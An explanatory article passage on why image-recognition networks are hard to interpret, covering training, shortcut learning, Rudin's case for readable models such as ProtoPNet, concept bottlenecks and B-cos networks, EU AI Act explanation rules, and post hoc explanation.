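# Interpretability of deep learning in computer vision: why image networks resist explanation and what links their inputs to their outputs

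## How an image network is trained and what explaining it means

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images, such as which animal a photograph shows, where the pedestrians are, or whether an X-ray contains a tumor. Its main tool is the deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs agree with a large set of examples. The trained network often works very well, but the procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any of the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, why such a network produces its outputs.

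Engineers train these networks because nobody knows how to program them directly. A programmer who wanted to write a cat detector by hand would have to code for some quality that countless cats share across different backgrounds and camera angles (*How Can AI ID a Cat?*, Quanta Magazine, 2025).

### From pixels to scores

A digital color image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is an array of 1,440,000 numbers. In lecture slides for the University of Washington, Farhadi and Kusupati (2023) call the difference between these numbers and what the image shows the "semantic gap". For example, moving the camera changes every pixel in a photograph of a cat, even though the photograph still shows a cat.

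The simplest way across the gap is a weighted sum. Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, works through an image of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant. With the lecture's illustrative weights, the score for "cat" is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

and the same sum with the weights for "dog" comes to 437.9, so the answer is "dog". Different weights would give a different answer, and training is the search for good ones.

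A neuron in a deep network computes a weighted sum of this kind and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers of neurons feed further layers. The nonlinear function is essential because any number of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

If every neuron takes in every pixel, the arrangement of the pixels makes no difference. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that such a network would act just as before if the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way, though no person could recognize anything. It would also have to learn cats in the bottom left corner separately from cats at the top. Convolutional networks avoid both problems by using filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels across three colors has 27 weights and a constant,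 while a neuron connected to the whole 800 by 600 photograph would need 1,440,000 weights. The network slides the filter over the image and computes the same sum at every position. This produces a new grid of numbers, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to that grid.

Filters combine neighboring regions in fewer layers than distant ones. *Transformers*, a chapter in an MIT computer vision textbook, gives a one-dimensional example. If the filters are three inputs wide, no neuron in a two-layer network connects to both the first input and the seventh, so combining them takes a third layer.

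The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch the way a language model treats a word. Cutting an image of height H and width W into patches P pixels on a side gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each of these patches is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 color values). A learned matrix turns that list into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network computes its class scores from the final state of one extra token that belongs to no patch.

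The layers of a transformer then alternate two operations. One is a small network that processes every token separately. The other, attention, moves information between tokens. From each token the network computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one token's query with another's key measures how well the two match. A function called softmax converts the matches into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the weighted sum of all the values. Leaving out a scaling constant:

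a = softmax(q·k₁, …, q·k_N), output = a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N

The attention weights a₁ to a_N depend on the image, as MIT's chapter stresses. Anyone interpreting the network therefore has to work out the attention pattern again for each image, whereas a convolutional filter is the same for all of them.

The two designs also differ in how much their builders fix beforehand. Every layer of a convolutional network has the two-dimensional neighborhood of pixels built in. A vision transformer has very little of this. At the start of training, its position vectors carry no information about where the patches lie, so it must learn all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested vision transformers with 86, 307 and 632 million weights. When trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labeled photographs, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of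 similar size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the convolutional networks, and the best reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. When builders fix less beforehand, the network's behavior depends more on the data and is harder to predict from the design.

Most current systems continue in that direction by starting from a foundation model, a large network that one group has pretrained on broad data and that others reuse. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a benchmark for spotting fake faces held up to a camera, compared 24 such networks without changing their weights. They ranged from versions of CLIP with 90 million weights to EVA-CLIP with 8.2 billion. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) groups more recent models by training objective. SigLIP 2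 is trained both to match images with text and to generate captions. DINOv3 learns by self-distillation, in which a network trains on targets produced by a copy of itself. V-JEPA 2.1 learns to predict visual features.

Many people now meet these networks as one component of a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about a picture in words. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how recent models gradually converged on one design, in which a pretrained vision encoder turns the image into vectors and a large language model generates text from them. According to *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), a single encoder usually excels in only one or two kinds of task, and encoders trained on image-text pairs do well at understanding an image as a whole but often underperform on tasks that need an output for every pixel. Building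 on pretrained encoders matters for explanation because a flaw in a shared encoder can reach every system that uses it, and because the training "label" is often whatever somebody wrote next to the picture rather than a category such as "cow".

### Loss, backpropagation and gradient descent

The training loop is much the same for all these designs. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Course slides from Georgia Tech divide the loop into three steps: run a small batch of examples forward through the network and compute the loss; go backward and compute, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly; then update all the weights at once by the rule

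w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its rate of change with respect to the weight, and η is the step size. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The list of these rates of change for all the weights is the gradient, which gives gradient descent its name.

The backward step must work out how each weight affects the loss, and a weight in an early layer does so only through everything that comes after it. Backpropagation computes this efficiently with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies rates of change along a path. Take the expression (x + y) × z with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The sum is 3 and the output is −12. The output changes by −4 for each unit of change in the sum, and the sum changes by 1 for each unit of change in x, so the output changes by −4 × 1 = −4 per unit of x. Raising x to −1.99 changes the output to −12.04, as expected.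 In a deep network, each layer passes its result back to the layer before, and one backward sweep gives the rate of change for every weight. In its history of the method, Adam Mickiewicz University's course text *Backpropagation* lists Bryson and Dreyfus in control theory in the early 1960s, Linnainmaa in 1970, and Werbos, who first applied the idea to neural networks in a 1974 thesis, before the work of Rumelhart and Hinton in the 1980s.

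In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in this loop. The common term "black box" is therefore a loose description of the network it produces. They name "complexity" as the obstacle to understanding, rather than "opacity". The difficulty lies in the number of parts and the way they interact. They also grant that understanding is still primitive and that engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error.

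### A classifier for cows and camels

Gradient descent can reduce a network's error without teaching it to recognize the objects in its images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them fails on cows at the beach because it could reduce its error by sorting landscapes.

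Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equally many of each. The classifier receives two cues, also coded +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of training images (an animal that lies down or stands half hidden can have a misleading outline). Background agrees in 95%. Given the label, the two cues go wrong independently of each other. The score is

z = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

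and the probability of "cow" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logistic loss for one image is ln(1 + e^(−yz)), which is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero.

Both weights start at zero, so every image gets a 50% probability and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. At that point, the rate of change of the loss with respect to each weight is minus one half of the average product of label and cue. That average is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 for shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for background. With step size 1, the first step gives weights of 0.40 and 0.45, and the loss falls to 0.41. A second step raises the weights to 0.63 and 0.73. The calculation uses only how often each cue agrees with the label, regardless of whether the cue belongs to the animal or the scenery.

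Training ends when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. A cow-like shape makes the odds 9 to 1 for a cow, and sand makes them 19 to 1 against. Because the cues are independent given the label, the odds multiply, and the final weights are the logarithms of these odds, ln 9 = 2.20 for shape and ln 19 = 2.94 for background. With these weights, the loss is 0.12.

| Image | Share of training images | Final score | Probability of "cow" |
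|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape on grass | 43% | +5.14 | 99.4% |
| Cow shape on sand | 7% | −0.75 | 32% |
| Camel shape on grass | 7% | +0.75 | 68% |
| Camel shape on sand | 43% | −5.14 | 0.6% |

Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the background determines every decision, and the classifier labels a cow on a beach as a camel, with a 32% probability of "cow". That probability matches the training data, where 9 in 28 images with a cow-like outline on sand are cows and the other 19 are camels with a misleading outline. The classifier is right 95% of the time on new images of the same kind, five points better than with shape alone, and no rule that uses only these two cues can do better. But if the photographs came from somewhere else and the background agreed with the label only half the time, accuracy would drop to 50%, while a classifier using shape would still score 90%.

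A small change in the data would have reversed the result. If the background had agreed in 85% of the training images, the same procedure would have given it a weight of 1.73, and shape would have determined every decision.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested whether a small neural network would rely on shape or color. They colored handwritten digits red or green so that the label agreed with the digit's shape 75% of the time and with its color 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training set. In the test set, they reversed the link between color and label. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets but 17.1% on the test set, far worse than guessing. A network trained on the same digits in gray scored 73.0% on the test set.

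How much a classifier relies on a cue depends on the scale of the cue's values as well as its reliability. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) gives another numerical version of the cow and camel problem, in which the animal's features determine the label completely but have values a hundred times smaller than those of the background. A classifier that uses only the animal therefore needs very large weights. In the hand-computed example, a perfect shape cue coded as +0.01 or −0.01 would receive a weight of 0.005 in the first step and add 0.00005 to the score of a cow, compared with 0.45 from a grass background.

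The example omits that a real network receives pixels and has to construct anything like "shape" or "background" from them. It takes experiments to find out how much real networks rely on such shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in training but fail when conditions change.

### Three meanings of "causal link"

Critics of deep learning sometimes object that a network's input and output are only correlated, not causally linked. This objection can mean three different things, and the example of the cow and camel classifier shows how they differ.

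A link between input and output can mean that the input causes the output. Replacing the sand with grass in the image of the cow on the beach, without changing the animal, raises the probability of "cow" from 32% to 99.4%. This is an intervention, the standard test of causation, in which someone sets a variable from outside and observes what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, treats the graph of a network's computations as its causal graph and defines an intervention as replacing the function that computes one value with a constant. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treated networks in this way to calculate the average causal effect of an input on an output. In the toy classifier, switching the background from sand to grass raises the probability of "cow" by 67 percentage points on average, and switching the shape from camel to cow raises it by 32. *Computing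 Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the same method to the causes of particular predictions when the inputs also influence one another. In this sense the objection is false, because any network whose output changes with its input has such a link. Even a network with random weights can have one, so pointing to the link does not reassure anyone.

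The phrase can also mean an account of the steps between input and output that makes sense to people. The toy classifier has one, since it consists of two named weights. For a transformer with 86 million weights, the full list of operations is a complete causal account, but no one can follow it. A useful account would be much shorter and still correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) turns that requirement into a test. For example, a proposed account of a network that adds three numbers might be that it first adds x and y, then adds z. If so, some group of neurons should hold the sum of x and y. The test runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the values of those neurons from the second run into the first. If the account is right, the output must be 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers disagree about how much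 of a large vision network can ever be explained this way.

The remaining meaning concerns whether the cues a network uses match what causes the label in the world outside the network. The toy classifier fails here because grass does not make an animal a cow, though the variant with 85% agreement shows that this failure depends on the data. It can also be hard to say what causes a label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which one character reports the researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's position that the pixels of a handwritten digit are an effect of the digit the writer had in mind, so a classifier infers the cause from its effect. The other character replies that the labels in most datasets are annotations, which a person writes after looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. Each is right about a different sort of label. When the label for an X-ray is a biopsy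 result, for example, the tumor causes both the label and what the image shows. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) raises a related difficulty. Invariant training is meant to keep only cues whose link with the label is stable, but the assumptions it needs are unlikely to hold for raw pixels, though they could hold for the hidden variables behind them. Whether networks have causal links in this sense is therefore disputed too, partly on the evidence and partly over which variables should count.

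The three do not always occur together. The cow and camel classifier responds causally to its input and is readable, but it uses the wrong cue.

### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models "interpretable" without defining the term, and distinguished two ideas it covers.

Transparency means understanding how a model works, and Lipton distinguishes three levels of it. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has a plain meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for instance that it always reaches the same solution. A post hoc explanation is information extracted after training, often without exposing the mechanism. It may be a sentence,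 a picture of what activates a neuron, a heatmap over the image, or training examples that the network represents similarly to the image.

The cow and camel classifier is transparent at all three levels, unlike a large transformer, which is transparent at none. Transparency did not improve the classifier's answer on the beach, but its practical benefit is that anyone who compared 2.94 with 2.20 could predict the error before the classifier was given a picture of a cow by the sea. Lipton warns, though, against assigning transparency by type of model. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and its weights can mislead. The link between vaccination and flu risk, for example, may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. People are not transparent at any of the three levels either. They justify their decisions afterwards,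 possibly by a different process from the one that made them. Post hoc explanations of networks are open to the same doubt, since they can be plausible and wrong, particularly when their designers tune them to satisfy an audience.

Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when a score on test data leaves out something they care about, and what it leaves out depends on who is asking. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis needs to know in which cases the model tends to fail, and may find a few similar past patients more useful than any account of the weights. A developer needs to know how the model will behave under new conditions. One pneumonia model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who gets care would have deprived these patients of the treatment that lowered their risk.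 Scientists look for hypotheses about causes, which they must test by experiment because the associations a model learns may not be causal. Loan applicants and defendants want to know whether a decision was fair and how to contest it, so they need an explanation with reasons that someone could show to be false. European rules on a right to explanation gave their demand legal weight. A heatmap that satisfies the doctor may therefore be useless in court, and a reassuring explanation is worse than none for a developer trying to find out whether the model relies on a background cue.

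Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some want to replace deep networks with readable models, some to explain single decisions afterwards, some to interpret the network's internal parts, some to supply causal structure, and some to rely on testing. Much of the disagreement is about four questions that experiments can address: whether explanations of single decisions are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computed; whether a neuron has one meaning or several; whether networks respond to the object or to what usually accompanies it; and how networks absorb human biases and stereotypes from their training pictures and words.

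## The view that deep networks are opaque and readable models should replace them

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for replacing opaque networks with readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people who decide about bail, medical treatment or loans should use inherently interpretable models, whose computation people can follow without a separate explanation method.

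### The case against explaining a black box

Rudin's main argument concerns networks that are explained by a second, simpler model. If the simple model always matches what the network computes, the network is unnecessary, because anyone could use the simple model instead. If it sometimes fails to match, for example in 10% of cases, its explanations are false in those cases, and a user who can't follow the network can't tell which cases they are. Rudin concludes that the user can then trust neither the explanation nor the network.

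An explanation can match all of a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gives the same label as the cow and camel classifier on every image, but the classifier also uses shape, which changes its confidence in that label. Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

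Rudin criticizes heatmaps for a different fault, which is that they leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Each shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them.

A deep network remains a black box even when its owner publishes every weight, unlike COMPAS, which is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. This is partly because of size. A person who spent one second on each weight of an 86-million-weight vision transformer would need 2.7 years without a break. Size would matter less if the weights acted separately, as they do in a single weighted sum, but in a deep network the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x − y) responds to x only when x is larger than y. A thousand such neurons can be on or off in up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰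 combinations, each with its own formula, and later layers build on the results. Training also does not assign meanings to neurons, since the loss can be the same whether one neuron responds to wings or twenty neurons respond to them together while also responding to other things.

### Why a readable model might be just as accurate

Rudin calls the common belief that accurate models must be opaque a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules that uses only age, sex and prior offenses had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes.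 If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

Rudin's general reason to expect such results is the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It is the set of all models that do almost as well as the best one. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the usual formula:

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

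Here F is the class of models under consideration, L is the loss, f* is the best model and ε is the extra loss someone will tolerate. In the cow and camel example, the loss is the error rate. Every classifier with positive weights and a larger weight on background than on shape makes the same decisions, so infinitely many tie at 5% error. A classifier with a single weight, on background, also has 5% error. If ε is 5 percentage points, the set also contains the classifier that uses shape alone, which has 10% error but is the only one of these that works on the beach. Someone who can read both single-feature models can choose between them for reasons that the error rate doesn't capture.

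*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves, under certain assumptions, that large Rashomon sets contain simple models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, explains the proof geometrically. Each model is a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the models differ. One assumption is that every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one. If the Rashomon set is packed with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit, each ball contains a simple model, because one lies within δ of its center. Since the balls don't overlap, the set contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

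The proof assumes that simple models come close to complex ones. This is plausible for a table about defendants, but for images it is not obvious what the simple models would be, and Rudin grants that a short list of pixels makes no sense as an explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for detecting a large Rashomon set, which is to run many different algorithms and see whether they perform about equally well. In computer vision, as Rudin acknowledges, deep networks perform much better than the alternatives. Even where a readable model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. The argument is therefore a reason to look for readable image models, but the evidence for them has to come from readable networks that people have built and measured.

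### ProtoPNet: comparing parts of an image with stored examples

An ornithologist explains an identification by pointing to a part of the bird and comparing it with a typical example. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network built around this kind of comparison.

Ordinary convolutional layers first turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a vector z of 128 to 512 numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each class, which makes 2,000 for CUB, a standard set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A prototype p is a vector of the same length as a cell. The network finds the cell closest to each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity score:

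s = max over all cells z of ln[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the similarity score finite when the match is perfect. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match with a prototype head of that species scored 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02), and the best match with the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447 (about 0.31). The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarity scores, so a person can check the final step by hand.

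Training has three stages. The first uses gradient descent to adjust the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Its loss includes one term that pulls at least one cell of each image toward a prototype of the right species and another that pushes the cells away from prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its species, so that people can see the patch it corresponds to. The third adjusts the final weights and drives those that link a prototype to other species toward zero, so the remaining evidence for a species is mostly resemblance to its own prototypes rather than a lack of resemblance to those of other species.

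Chen and colleagues compared six versions of ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on photographs cropped to the bird. The differences in accuracy ranged from 2.9 points better (78.0% against 75.1%, with the older VGG-19 network as the base) to 3.5 points worse (78.0% against 81.5%, with ResNet-152). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%. Later designs did better. *ProtoSolo* (2025) lists 83.6% on CUB for ST-ProtoPNet and 82.0% for PIP-Net. Much of the gain since then comes from foundation models. In *DisParQ* (2026), Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues put PIP-Net on top of DINOv2 and reached 88.9%, against 90.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same encoder.

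The comparison is an explanation only if the network's similarity scores match human judgments of similarity. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that they may not. Compressing images as JPEGs left the patches looking the same to people but sharply lowered the similarity scores. The cause lies in the convolutional layers, which are as opaque as in any other network. A person can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic from the similarity scores onward, but not how those layers turn a patch of feathers into a particular vector.

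Defenders have responded with prototypes that people recognize more easily. A common measure is purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show the same part of the bird. The original ProtoPNet has a purity of 0.44. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that lets users split a prototype that confuses, for example, heads with wings. Splitting ten such prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy. Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people to match prototypes to one of four regions in a new image. People chose correctly 60% of the time for PIP-Net and 69% for DisParQ, where guessing would give 25%. These are improvements, but people were still wrong about three times in ten with DisParQ. High purity also doesn't resolve the problem shown by the compression result, since a prototype whose matches are all heads can still give a low score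 to a head that people see as identical.

### Concept bottleneck models: naming what the image shows

A patch of feathers has no name, so the user has to guess whether its color, texture or shape matters. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, required the network to use named concepts. One part of the model predicts the concepts from the image, and another predicts the label from the concepts alone:

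c = g(x), y = f(c)

For birds, the model predicts 112 attributes from a photograph, such as "has a red wing", and uses them to predict the species. For knee X-rays, it predicts ten clinical signs and uses them to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. A radiologist who notices a wrong sign can correct it, and the model then computes a new grade.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two ways to train the pair. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values and g learns separately to predict them. In joint training, both learn at once from a combined loss:

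L = L_label + λ × L_concept

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks. More recent versions use CLIP to help find their concepts. For three of these, Pardyl and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 79.5% (DN-CBM), 79.3% (CDM) and 78.9% (CFM), compared with 80.2% for CLIP itself.

The most serious objection is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose two species both have red wings, and no other concept separates them. If the "red wing" score reflects only whether the wings are red, the model can only guess between the species, for a label loss of ln 2 = 0.69. A jointly trained model can instead output a probability of 0.95 for "red wing" on one species and 0.85 on the other. If f gives that score a weight of 100 and a threshold of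 0.90, it identifies the species with 99.3% confidence, and the label loss falls below 0.01. The lower score raises the concept loss on its images by 0.11, but Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for birds, so this adds only 0.001 to the total loss. Gradient descent therefore strongly favors the leak. A person who reads "red wing: yes" for both birds can't tell how the model distinguished them.

Independent training removes this incentive, because f learns without the graded scores. Rounding each concept to yes or no also closes this channel. Both remedies keep the model from using information missing from the concept list, which can reduce accuracy. They also don't guarantee that the model uses the right part of the image to detect a concept. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains, the training labels for birds are the same for every photograph of a species. *Benchmarking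 and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) reports that, because the original annotations are noisy, researchers assign a concept to all of a species' photographs if more than half of them have it. A photograph in which a branch hides the wing therefore still has the label "red wing", and the network can get that label right only by using something else in the picture, such as the beak or the forest.

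Labeling concepts also takes a lot of work. Annotating 112 concepts in 11,788 photographs requires 1.3 million judgments, and a new task needs a new list of concepts. Current methods avoid this work by finding concepts automatically. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains such a bottleneck to imitate a black-box network. The bottleneck matched the network's accuracy on most of six datasets, came within two points on photographs of dogs and on skin lesions, and did better on flowers. On three of the datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of its own full accuracy.

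DisParQ combines a bottleneck with a dictionary of prototypes, which it learns without class labels or text. DINOv2, with its weights unchanged, turns the image into patch vectors. The method compares these vectors with 1,024 prototypes, selects at most 16 for the image, and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A second code records how each selected part looks in this image, such as the type of wheel on a car. A small transformer has to reconstruct DINOv2's summary of the whole image from this description alone, and a linear classifier makes its prediction from the reconstruction. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues delete one part from the description, run the transformer again and measure how far the score falls.

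| Readable model | Test | Accuracy | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | Birds, cropped | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Birds, cropped | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| PIP-Net on DINOv2 | Birds | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| DisParQ on DINOv2 | Birds | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| DN-CBM on CLIP | ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| DisParQ on DINOv2 | ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.4% |

The 0.2-point gap on ImageNet is the best evidence so far that Rudin was right about accuracy in vision. It is less clear whether DisParQ is readable in Rudin's sense. Its intermediate description uses discrete codes, so information can't leak through small differences in a score. But DINOv2 and the transformer that turns the codes back into a summary are both ordinary networks. Removing the appearance codes lowers accuracy by 12.2 points, so they hold much of the information the classifier uses, but the user study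 tested only whether people recognized the parts. The concepts also weren't named in advance, so a person has to infer from examples what each one stands for. That inference is a post hoc explanation of the concept and can be wrong in the way Rudin describes. Pardyl and colleagues warn that even coherent-looking concepts may encode spurious correlations.

### B-cos networks: one linear map per image

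B-cos networks keep the usual layers and change the arithmetic inside them. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum, w·x, equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. In Böhle and colleagues' *B-cos Networks* (2022), w has length one and the neuron raises the cosine to a power B while keeping its sign:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign(cos(x, w)) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w·x)

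With B = 1, this is a plain weighted sum. With B = 2, take the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5. The weight vector w = (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as x, so a neuron with these weights outputs 5. A neuron with w = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with x and outputs 5 × 0.36 = 1.8, where an ordinary neuron would output 3. Larger values of B suppress poorly aligned neurons more strongly.

The right-hand side of the formula shows that the neuron is still a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the input. For the input (3, 4), the second neuron acts as if its weights were (0.6, 0). Each layer is therefore a matrix that depends on the image, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single one:

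f(x) = W(x) x

A pixel's contribution is its value times its entry in W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the score. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that networks that replace negative numbers with zero allow a similar rewriting, but their weights for a given image don't generally show what the network responds to. In a B-cos network, by contrast, a neuron reaches its maximum output only if its weights point in the same direction as its input. Since the loss favors a high score for the right class, training by gradient descent turns the weights toward patterns in images of that class. Böhle and colleagues found that common convolutional networks kept a similar accuracy on ImageNet with B-cos neurons. *B-cos GNNs* applies the design to networks for graph data, and *COMIX* (2025) combines it with prototypes.

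This avoids one side of Rudin's dilemma, because the linear map reproduces the score exactly. However, the map holds for only one image, and the contributions it gives can mislead about what would happen if the image changed. In the example above, the second input has an effective weight of 0 and contributes nothing to the output of 1.8. Yet changing that input from 4 to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input vector then points in the same direction as w.

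### What the law could require and what it does require

Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger rule would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so companies would have to try those methods.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril renewed the stronger demand in November 2026. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes his argument that lawmakers could easily oblige operators to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril restates Rudin's dilemma, adds that nobody has resolved it since, and criticizes specialists who now study users' psychology to make them trust black boxes. He considers the obstacle commercial, because no one will pay for a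 short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin had made the same point about COMPAS and suggested paying developers a lump sum to release readable models to the public.

Such a law would be easier to apply to a list of three rules than to an image network. A court would have to decide whether 83.2% accuracy is equal to 83.4%, and whether a model counts as interpretable when people can read only the middle part of it. Even two models with the same average score may not be equal, since networks with the same test accuracy can behave differently after deployment.

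The European Union's AI Act contains no such rule. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any ability the system has to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a well-documented deep network even if an equally accurate readable model exists.

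These obligations don't apply yet. An amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

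*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's text, gives people a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects for which a deployer relies on most kinds of Annex III system. A person who considers that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People may not be able to use this right before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them have been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain those rules, while Article 86 itself is in Chapter IX.

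*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, holds that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision. Article 86 does not specify how a deployer should produce these explanations, and it does not expressly require them to match what the model computed. Rudin criticized Europe's earlier data protection rules for the same omission. A deployer could try to comply by keeping the deep network and adding a post hoc explanation.

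## The view that single decisions can be explained after training

Defenders of post hoc explanation start from the fact that accurate deep networks are already in use. A doctor who has to act on one diagnosis needs the reason for that diagnosis more than a theory of the whole network.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Its example of the first is a model that diagnoses flu, with an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can judge that list without knowing anything about machine learning.

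Explanations of several predictions can also help people judge the model as a whole. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. On websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who chose between them by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

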